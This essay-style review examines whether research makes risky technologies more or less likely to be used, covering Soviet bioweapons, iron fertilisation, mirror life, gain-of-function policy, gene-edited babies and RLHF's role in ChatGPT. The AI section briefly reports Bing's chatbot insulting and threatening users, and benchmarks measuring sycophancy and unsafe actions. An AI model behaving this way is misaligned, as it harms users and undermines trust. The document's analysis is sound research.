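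The British draft included a ban on research, according to Leitenberg, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it. The treaty therefore prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but not studying them. According to Kissinger's briefing, the draft also did not provide for on-site inspections, relying instead on investigations of violations under United Nations auspices. Vannoy had warned in October 1969 that without inspections the United States had "zero capability" of telling whether another country was producing the weapons. William Cargo of the State Department replied in effect that this mattered less if the United States had already decided to give them up. That was a reasonable way to judge what the United States would lose under the treaty, but without inspections the treaty could do little to restrain a country that intended to cheat.

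The Soviet Union cheated on a very large scale. Its programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Regis therefore considers Nixon's decision naive. Tucker finds this too harsh, and thinks many more countries would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. If he is right, the American programme had an unusual deterrent effect, because it gave the United States a working arsenal that it could destroy as an example to others. But the example would have been less necessary if the United States had never built the arsenal or published so much about it.

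None of the Soviet weapons were used during the Cold War, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But the programme was very hard to stop. In 1986 Soviet officials discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping everything else. After Pasechnik defected in 1989, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close the programme, but Gorbachev denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge. The officers kept their posts, and later that year the United States and Britain said the work was continuing.

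This is stronger evidence of momentum than anything in Plowshare's history, because the programme's managers kept it going after a president had promised to end it. Western aid helped convert the civilian laboratories to medical and commercial work, much as the Americans had done with theirs, but the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. Talks on inspecting them collapsed in 1996, and in 2014 Leitenberg still could not say whether or when the offensive programme had ended.

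## Studies that cooled interest: ocean iron fertilisation and mirror bacteria

In two fields, scientists themselves advised against going further, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme continued even after a president ordered it closed. Many oceanographers came to doubt ocean iron fertilisation, a way of removing carbon dioxide from the air, after a series of experiments at sea. Biologists never built mirror bacteria, a kind of artificial microbe, but warned against making them.

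### What the iron experiments measured

Microscopic algae take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and the sea then absorbs more of it from the air. In large parts of the ocean a shortage of iron limits their growth, so adding a little iron can set off a bloom. The oceanographer John Martin, who helped propose using iron this way in 1988, reportedly joked that half a tanker of it would bring on an ice age. Most of the carbon soon returns to the water as animals and bacteria consume the algae. Carbon has to sink to about 500 to 1,000 metres to stay out of the atmosphere for a century or more.

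*The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials* (Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 large trials of ocean iron fertilisation that scientists ran between 1993 and 2009. In each, a ship released dissolved iron sulphate into its wake, and researchers watched the patch for 10 to 40 days. The trials used between 350 and 4,000 kilograms of iron each, and the largest patches covered about 300 square kilometres. Where the water lacked iron but had plenty of other nutrients, algae bloomed and carbon dioxide in the surface water fell.

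Researchers learned much less about storage. They detected sinking carbon in at least five of the trials, and estimated that 1,000 to 8,000 tonnes per trial left the surface layer. Only one team had suitable instruments for following the particles to great depths. In the open ocean, about 10% of sinking carbon reaches 500 metres or deeper on average, but the share can be about 50% after a bloom of diatoms (algae with glassy shells). If those shares applied to the trials, each stored between 100 and 4,000 tonnes, a range too wide to distinguish a good method from a poor one.

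Even so, hopes of lasting storage fell. The water quickly lost more than 75% of the added iron, which stuck to sinking particles. For every atom of iron, the trials sent 1,000 to 8,000 atoms of carbon downwards, compared with as many as 174,000 near some islands that supply iron naturally. A bloom also uses up nutrients that algae elsewhere would have used later. RealClimate's *Thin soup and a thin story* (2007) cited research showing that more growth in one part of the ocean usually means less in another, and asked why anyone should pay to fertilise water that nature would soon fertilise anyway. The last trial, LOHAFEX in 2009, was disappointing because little carbon sank. The water held too little silicon for diatoms, and small animals ate the algae that grew instead.

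Some of the most damaging evidence came from a study of a natural bloom in the Southern Ocean, in which researchers added no iron. They reported in January 2009 that the bloom stored less carbon than expected. According to Mongabay's *Iron fertilization of oceans less effective in sequestering carbon than previously estimated* (2009), this cast doubt on claims that the method could capture up to 30% of human emissions. Hein de Baar, a Dutch oceanographer, said the method was no longer viable.

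The doubts also predated most of the field trials. Chisholm, Falkowski and Cullen (2001), in *Dis-Crediting Ocean Fertilization*, had already rejected advocates' claims that fertilisation was easy to control and mimicked nature. The trials therefore explain only part of the loss of interest.

### Evidence, rules and a taboo

Bodansky and Parker gave the trials most of that credit. In Issues in Science and Technology, they wrote that major policy reports became less favourable to the method and that funders turned to other ways of removing carbon dioxide. They cited a study in which fewer than 10% of experts who favoured a mix of removal methods wanted to include ocean iron fertilisation. The Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering had also rated it low for effectiveness and safety. Bodansky and Parker gave no funding figures, so it is unclear how much money moved to other methods.

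Discouraging results did not immediately reduce interest in ocean iron fertilisation. In *Ocean fertilization*, Strong, Cullen and Chisholm (2009) complained that interest and investment in the method as a climate measure had "only grown and intensified". They thought scientists already knew enough to rule out using it to address climate change, but not using it to study ocean life.

By then governments had begun to restrict ocean fertilisation. In May 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked countries to prevent it until there was an adequate scientific case for it. They exempted small studies in coastal waters, but this helped researchers little because most iron-poor water is far from land. That October the parties to the London Convention and its protocol, which control dumping at sea, agreed that countries should allow only "legitimate scientific research". In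 2013 they voted to make limits of this kind legally binding, but more than a decade later too few countries had ratified the change for it to take effect.

These rules slowed research as well as commercial projects. In January 2009 the German government suspended LOHAFEX while its ship was on the way to the site, after environmental groups said the experiment broke the 2008 decision on biodiversity. The government let it proceed about two weeks later.

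The rules were partly a response to scientific doubts, so their influence is hard to separate from that of the findings. But if findings alone had determined interest, a favourable result should have revived it. In 2012, the team that had followed particles to great depths in a 2004 experiment reported signs that carbon had sunk fast and far. No new trial followed, and when researchers proposed one in 2024, Scientific American described the technique as having been "taboo for more than a decade".

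Despite the taboo, in July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company backed by the Indigenous village of Old Massett, put roughly 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada. It hoped to feed salmon and sell carbon credits. The businessman Russ George led the work. His earlier company, Planktos, had planned a release near the Galápagos Islands but gave up in 2008 for lack of money. The idea that iron could help salmon came from a 2008 volcanic eruption in Alaska, whose ash fed a huge plankton bloom. Some scientists thought the bloom had helped young salmon, but others later disputed this.

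The Canadian release counts as use of the technology because its purpose was to increase fish stocks and store carbon. Bodansky and Parker do not mention it. It took place after all 13 trials, so the doubts those trials raised did not deter George. The trials had also shown a method that worked, although George might have managed without them, since tipping iron from a ship takes little skill. The Canadian authorities investigated, and the company never made a second release.

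### Plans for new trials

Some scientists never gave up on further experiments. In *Ocean iron fertilization experiments*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2018) reviewed the earlier trials with a planned Korean one in mind. In 2024 a consortium led by Ken Buesseler, an oceanographer at Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, published a research programme. In Newswise's *Newly published article outlines case for considering adding iron to the ocean*, Buesseler called it the first specific plan that marine scientists had jointly endorsed in over a decade. The consortium hoped to begin as early as 2026, but in February of that year it was still working towards permits. In September the institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research* (2026) announced a wider group that would agree on common standards.

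The proposed trial would add 10 to 50 tonnes of iron to a patch of the north-east Pacific 30 to 50 kilometres across. Researchers would follow it for at least three to six months, long enough to see the bloom die and measure what sinks. The Southern Ocean could probably store more carbon, but the oceanographer Margaret Leinen says in Bigelow Laboratory for Ocean Sciences' *Scientists Make Case for Ocean Iron Fertilization Field Trials* (2026) that governance and logistics make it a "far riskier" site for a first large experiment. The rules therefore allow research but still influence where it happens.

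This plan could either deter or enable use. Buesseler and colleagues say they would stop if oxygen fell too far, algal toxins built up or they could not measure the stored carbon with confidence. They also want to reduce costs, set a precedent for permits on the high seas and publish protocols for others to follow if governments chose to go ahead. They add that the findings could help commercial operators work safely. They argue that the work should happen soon because fertilisation is cheap, possibly under $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and companies might otherwise start without good science.

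Estimates of what the method could achieve are still modest, so better evidence doesn't explain the revival. A study published in *Nature* in July 2026 modelled 60 years of fertilisation in ten ocean regions. According to AlphaGalileo's *Adding iron to the ocean can remove CO2*, it found that the method would remove between 0.14 and 0.70 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of current emissions, and over half of the gas would return to the air within decades if fertilisation stopped. Damage would depend on where the iron was added. Nature Asia's *Reducing the ecological footprint of ocean iron fertilization* (2026) reports that fertilising 0.35% of the ocean, in the equatorial Pacific, reduced the mass of larger drifting animals by at least 10%, whereas fertilising 0.2% of the Southern Ocean increased it by 10%.

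Adam Martiny, one of the researchers, nevertheless thinks the method is worth looking into. Expectations have changed more than the evidence has. In 1988 iron fertilisation seemed to offer a complete answer to global warming, so a small contribution looked like failure. Many climate scientists now expect the world to need several ways of removing carbon dioxide, so a cheap method that stores a little may be worth having. In terms of the worked model, the benefit of a method that works has risen, which can reverse a decision even if the findings stay the same.

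Volcanoes, wildfires and dust storms have shown that algae grow when iron reaches the ocean. Some advocates think this natural evidence makes further trials unnecessary. Toro (2026), in *Natural experiments prove phytoplankton carbon removal works*, argues that it already proves the method works. But nobody comprehensively studied the recent eruption and fires that Buesseler and colleagues discuss, so the fate of the carbon and the side effects remain uncertain.

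Interest in iron fertilisation therefore paused rather than ended. In the 2000s, the most likely users were companies that hoped to sell carbon credits, and they needed customers who believed the method worked. The research made that harder to believe, which probably prevented some releases of iron. The new trials could make the method credible again.

### A microbe that nobody has built

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each, with left-handed building blocks in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. In theory it would function as an ordinary bacterium does, but immune systems might not recognise it, because they identify microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and predators that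 keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it for the same reason. It could still live on nutrients that have no handedness.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) traces concern about mirror organisms back to 1992. Funders still saw making a mirror cell as an attractive scientific challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

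In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning in *Science*. In a longer technical report, many of the same people concluded that nobody should develop mirror bacteria. Several had previously worked towards creating mirror life, including the warning's first author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who was an investigator on the 2019 grant.

The researchers had no mirror bacterium to test, so they reasoned from what biologists knew about immunity, ecology and mirror molecules. An official German biosafety committee examined their analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, later used computer simulations and found that few existing antibiotics would be likely to work against mirror bacteria.

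Testing the danger of mirror bacteria directly would require creating them. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) point out that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. Indirect evidence can still be enough to justify giving up the idea if the possible harm is much greater than the benefit. If the harm were 10,000 times as large, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of it would be enough. The benefits of mirror bacteria appear to be small. Their clearest use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicines, which chemists can already make without them. The possible benefits of iron fertilisation are larger and its harms are probably easier to reverse, so the decision about whether to use it depends more on careful measurement.

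The mirror-cell researchers probably also found it easier to change course than Livermore's nuclear engineers had. They could go on making mirror molecules or artificial cells of ordinary handedness, and few of them lost their careers by giving up mirror life.

### What funders and governments did next

Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but none was in place when Ireland wrote in February 2026. Five months later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) observed in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had still not set out any policy response.

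Kalra and colleagues propose that the United States commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying. They also advise early cooperation with China and warn against secrecy. Several biological weapons programmes began out of fear that an enemy had one, so a promise that doesn't depend on a rival's behaviour could prevent a similar race. The promise would be hard to keep if the United States strongly suspected a rival.

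The warning's deterrent effect cannot yet be measured, because mirror life is estimated to be about 10 to 30 years away and nobody would have made it by now even without the warning. So far, researchers have scaled back or abandoned the earlier programmes, and in October 2025 Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to make mirror bacteria. They estimated that a concerted effort might cost $500 million to $1 billion, which gives large funders considerable power to prevent one. But people may also have learned of a possible weapon from the warning, and Kalra and colleagues think somebody might pursue mirror life for that purpose if they believed they could control it.

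### Disagreement over the danger and the line

Work on the components continues. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs, and chemists are producing larger ones. The most disputed component is a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in cells that builds proteins. It would make mirror proteins much easier to manufacture, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept its use outside cells if no one ever put it into an organism.

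Scientists at a workshop in Washington in September 2025 discussed where research towards mirror bacteria should stop. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records their individual opinions, not a joint conclusion. Andrew Ellington suggested a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Joel Schneider asked how easily a mirror ribosome would lead to an organism that could reproduce, since there might be major technical hurdles between the two. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, thought natural barriers might limit progress. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to settle on measures for reducing the risk.

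Others questioned the danger itself. Karl Thompson told the workshop that significant evidence was missing, including on how mirror organisms would compete with natural ones. Some researchers doubt that immune systems would be unable to respond, because immune systems rely partly on sugars whose handedness already varies between species. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that scientists may have a vested interest in protecting their own research. However, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the workshop, has an opposing interest, because it was founded to address the risks of mirror life and eleven of the warning's authors advise it.

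Laboratory work could resolve part of this disagreement. Fady wants researchers to test whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria, and says suitable experiments need not develop any technology for making them. Reassuring results could also weaken the case against making the bacteria. A statement signed at a biotechnology conference in Asilomar, California, in 2025 opposes creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks".

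## Research meant to make a technology safe

Protective research, such as the immune tests Fady wants for mirror bacteria, can make use or misuse of a technology more likely in three main ways.

Safety research can remove a defect that was holding back a technology's use. Plowshare's engineers designed cleaner explosives to try to reduce fallout, a major objection to digging canals with nuclear blasts. Safety research can also spread dangerous skills or materials, since people who develop a vaccine against a biological weapon usually have to handle the organism used in it. And it can reassure regulators and the public, who may take a committee's list of safety conditions as permission to go ahead.

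The effect of safety research depends on what would have happened without it. The research changes little if somebody else would soon have found the same fix, or if readers of a reassuring report had already made up their minds.

### Biodefence and the anthrax letters

After Nixon confined American work on biological weapons to defence, much of it took place at an Army medical institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where scientists developed vaccines. In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people caught anthrax, and five died.

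The U.S. Department of Justice, in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the institute, had posted the letters alone. Genetic tests had led the FBI to a flask of spores that Ivins had made and kept. Just before each posting, he had worked alone late at night in the laboratory that held the flask, and he could not give investigators a good reason. They ruled out everyone else with access to the spores. Ivins took his own life in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

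At the FBI's request, the National Research Council independently reviewed the laboratory science. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The council thought the Justice Department had overstated the link, partly because some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. It could not tell what skills the attacker had needed. It also wanted a fuller review of inconsistent traces of the same strain at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. The council took no position on Ivins's guilt and did not assess the rest of the criminal evidence, such as his late nights in the laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, Ivins's lawyer said there was no evidence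 against him, and Rush Holt, a congressman from the area where the letters were posted, doubted that the FBI's evidence would stand up in court.

Whoever posted the letters almost certainly used bacteria that research had preserved and distributed. The Justice Department and the reviewers agreed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The Army institute received the strain, and laboratories around the world later obtained it. The Justice Department knew of no other natural outbreak of the strain. If Ivins was guilty, the attacker's training also came from biodefence.

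If the alleged motive is right, the case is an extreme example of a research constituency protecting its programme. Ivins had worked on an anthrax vaccine programme for more than 20 years. Critics doubted the vaccine's potency and blamed it for illness among Gulf War veterans, and he feared the programme would end. The U.S. Department of Justice says the programme "was suddenly rejuvenated" after the attacks. On this account, a scientist working on a defence against anthrax carried out an attack that made the defence seem necessary. But investigators also described him as severely mentally ill, and one man's crime is poor evidence of what other scientists would do to save their programmes.

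The government responded to the letters by spending far more on biodefence, which gave more people access to dangerous organisms. That access may have increased the risk of another attack from inside a laboratory, but the spending also paid for vaccines, drugs and tests that would reduce the harm from an attack by anyone.

### Fifteen years of rules on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, often to learn which natural threats to prepare for. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, said they had made forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The teams hoped their results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that a virus might escape or someone might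 copy the work. An American advisory board first asked journals to withhold details, then supported publication of revised papers in 2012.

In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a panel of officials to weigh the risks and benefits of such studies before it funded them. The panel reviewed only a few projects. Suspicion that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan made the dispute over this research much more bitter.

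President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for stricter rules within months. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said at the signing that such research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. In September, the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that the agency still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

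The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that makes an organism more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review any project that might produce such a result before an agency can fund it. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on the possible consequences of the research.

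A footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. The policy was an official American response to the mirror-life warning, issued in the same month that Parker and colleagues complained that governments had not responded.

The ban has large gaps. It covers only research with federal money, and the government says it would need new legislation to stop all such work by American organisations. It also exempts most purely computational research, including designing new organisms on a computer. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their own guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until that guidance and the review system are in place.

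Nobody yet knows how strict the policy will be. It bans the most dangerous research, but another footnote requires officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that stopping some of the research the policy covers would hamper the response to future outbreaks.

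There is no public evidence that anyone has used the 2011 findings in an attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks are rare and the papers are still available. The more immediate danger is an accidental escape from a laboratory, which would not count as use because nobody would have intended it, but could kill as many people as a deliberate release. Judging protective research by whether it helps an attacker, as is usual, therefore leaves out much of the risk.

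### A report on gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers called it irresponsible to proceed. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said the technique was not ready for people, but that trials to prevent serious disease could eventually be acceptable if they met a long list of conditions.

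Readers disagreed about what the committee had said. *Science* called the report a "yellow light" and Ars Technica called it a "green light", according to *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*. The Center for Genetics and Society also called it a green light in *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*. It quoted a recommendation that clinical trials "should be permitted" but left out the rest of the sentence, which allowed trials only within a strict regulatory framework.

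He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, read the report in a similar way but welcomed it. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* reports that in March 2017 he wrote, in a document for hospital ethics reviewers, that the Academies had just approved embryo editing for serious disease "for the first time". In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, and told a summit in Hong Kong that he had followed the committee's guidelines.

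Begley (2019) reports in *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos* that this claim horrified the committee's members. "It was a shock," said Richard Hynes, a co-chair. The experiment did not meet the conditions. It was meant to protect the girls from HIV, which doctors can prevent in safer ways, and the edits mostly missed their target.

The Academies' report probably didn't give He Jiankui the idea. Chinese investigators later found that he had assembled a team in June 2016, eight months before it came out, and had forged his ethics approval. If the approval was forged, the document that cited the Academies may never have persuaded a genuine reviewer. *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?* raises the possibility that such reports, and the ethics meetings he attended, made him expect approval from other scientists. It also mentions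 a favourable report by Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, but that appeared in July 2018, after the pregnancy had begun. He used the Academies' report as a justification, but the surviving evidence doesn't show that he would have stopped without it.

The Academies first responded to the births by restating their 2017 conclusions. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British geneticist, later said the 2017 report had dealt with principles. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, wanted a new commission to settle technical standards and asked, in Begley's article, "What, specifically, would you need for a green light?" In 2020 the commission said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with edited embryos until scientists could reliably make precise changes, and it described how a first, very limited use might proceed. Exact standards are harder to misquote than principles, but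 they give researchers a clearer route to approval.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime from 2021. The US Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that implant edited embryos since the end of 2015, and it kept renewing the ban. The twins' birth resulted from an unauthorised use of embryo editing, but it probably made legal use less likely for some years.

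### From alignment research to ChatGPT

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as alignment research. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly.

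Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017, helped originate the method. He wanted to study more ambitious ways of supervising AI, but most researchers he spoke to thought training with expensive human judgements was impractical. That year he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a simulated figure could learn a backflip from people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020, and then used it to make InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

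In results published in early 2022, human raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was more than 100 times larger. The method had removed a serious defect in GPT-3, which contained a great deal of knowledge but often continued a user's text instead of answering the question. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in a similar way, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

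Christiano defended his work on human feedback in a January 2023 post that drew strong criticism. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared, guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited most of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback. He argued that earlier chatbots had failed largely because developers couldn't stop them making controversial remarks, and that almost nobody outside the alignment community had built the training system needed to do so.

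Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, gave several replies:

- Researchers need to try simple methods of alignment before they can study how those methods fail.
- Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, so the method added little to profits at the time.
- Other people would have developed it anyway, and Christiano named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done "this or something else equally good".
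- Keeping AI clumsy would have hidden its real abilities, and progress would have been more sudden when people discovered them.

Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. In the comments, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought it closer by one to four weeks. The $10 billion that Habryka cited was only 2% to 5% of the $200 billion to $500 billion he thought the world was investing in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact mainly because OpenAI had trained it to converse with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and because few people had noticed how good language models already were.

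Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have been talked out of the work. If only Christiano had stayed away, somebody else would probably have built the system soon afterwards, but the delay might have been much longer if everyone who worked on it for safety reasons had stayed away. Another commenter argued that if the work was inevitable, Christiano's contribution had no benefit either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters, which is true but applies equally to the harm.

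The critics also had some evidence from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. One outside commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback and suggested that the result was commercially useless. A comparison of two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT points the other way, since Christiano saw only modest gains from the one with full reinforcement learning. But the weaker model had also learned from answers that people had rated highly, so the comparison does not show what would have happened without human feedback.

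The method removed a defect that had made language models hard to sell. Nobody has shown how much alignment researchers sped this up, and the estimates of days or weeks are guesses by people with a stake in the answer. Rival companies adopted the method quickly, which suggests that it was valuable and that they could soon have developed it themselves.

### How closely safety scores track ability

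If work on safety often makes AI more useful, scores on safety tests may rise simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and combined the results into a single ability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then correlated the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety test, where 100% means the two rankings match exactly and −100% means one reverses the other.

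| What the test rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Resisting attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

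For comparison, the tests of ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety tests they examined largely measured ability. They call presenting gains in ability as progress on safety "safetywashing", and recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report its correlation with ability. The first row of the table is especially relevant to human feedback, because that method trains models to give answers people prefer.

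These figures don't show that safety research makes models more capable. Larger models may know more about ethics whatever safety researchers do. The negative figures show that some dangers grow with ability, so a company can't rely on more capable models to be safer in every way.

Later studies mostly support the finding that the relationship between safety and general capability depends on the test. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and a popular measure of general quality.

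The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are unsafe. Its correlation with general knowledge was 71% when the score counted both correct alarms and correct all-clears, but 16% when it counted only the correct all-clears. The second figure fell from 85% to 16% when they expanded the group from nine models to 20. Results from a few dozen models, including those in the table, could therefore change as researchers test more models.

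*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering 53 models and 48 usable tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability than with other tests of the same property. The correlation was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse. One popular measure of bias, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, correlated with reasoning.

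Testing one model before and after applying a safety method shows more directly whether the method increases ability. OpenAI did something close to this with InstructGPT. Training on human feedback made the model's answers more truthful and less toxic, and people liked them much better, but the model did slightly worse on some standard tests of ability. Those tests would not have measured the improvement that made ChatGPT a commercial success.

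## Comparing many technologies, and the problem of which cases are counted

Someone who thinks research enables use can cite ChatGPT or the Soviet biological weapons programme, and someone who thinks it deters use can cite the American canal study. Several researchers have instead collected many cases and looked for patterns. None set out to measure whether research makes use more likely, but their collections are the nearest thing to a comparison across technologies.

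### Collections of abandoned and contested technologies

For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped found, looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harm to others. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picks promising ones to investigate.

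*Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that AI Impacts had investigated by late 2023: SRM, nuclear power, and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. For each, the group recorded who gave up the technology, how much it would have been worth, over what period they held back, and why. It listed another eleven plausible cases that it had not investigated, including biological weapons and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

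In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, who studied all three cases, concluded from SRM that "preventing research can prevent implementation". Scientists had published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering until the chemist Paul Crutzen broke a taboo on the subject in 2006. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. But opponents had blocked outdoor experiments, and Heninger thought large countries would not use SRM until such experiments had measured its effects and risks.

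This is a plausible account of what is holding SRM back, but governments may not have wanted it yet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of Heninger's three cases, says it is unsurprising that nobody has used SRM, because global warming has not yet become very costly. The summary also says it is often unclear who would have benefited. SRM might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but a single large country might gain only about $10 billion a year, a much weaker incentive.

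Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has a much longer list, which he has described as about 160 candidate cases. Many need further analysis, and his ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to advanced AI are subjective. He grouped some of the cases by cause in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Infighting or diplomatic bargaining ended other projects. Restraint seemed to reflect real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases.

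Maas wants to show that governments can give up technologies they have strong reasons to want. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that, but not how often it happens. The nuclear weapons item on his list comes closer to a rate. Countries have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. That count is more informative than a list of cancelled projects because it includes every known programme, whether or not it was abandoned.

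Low, Baum and Sovacool (2022), in *Taking it outside*, studied opposition to early climate experiments. They screened 44 experiments, planned or completed since 1990, and examined 21 closely. These covered ocean fertilisation, two kinds of SRM, protecting ice, and spreading crushed rock that absorbs carbon dioxide. For each, they looked at the original design, the risks its planners had considered, who opposed it and how, the planners' response, and what the episode meant for later work.

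They found that a network of environmental groups had developed a strategy it could reuse against almost any experiment. The groups warned of a slippery slope, pointed to local harm and a lack of consent, cited a United Nations "moratorium", and pressured the host government. Projects that avoided the word "geoengineering" and stressed local benefits met less opposition. In 2011, for example, scientists who described their work as atmospheric science released particles into clouds off California without any protest.

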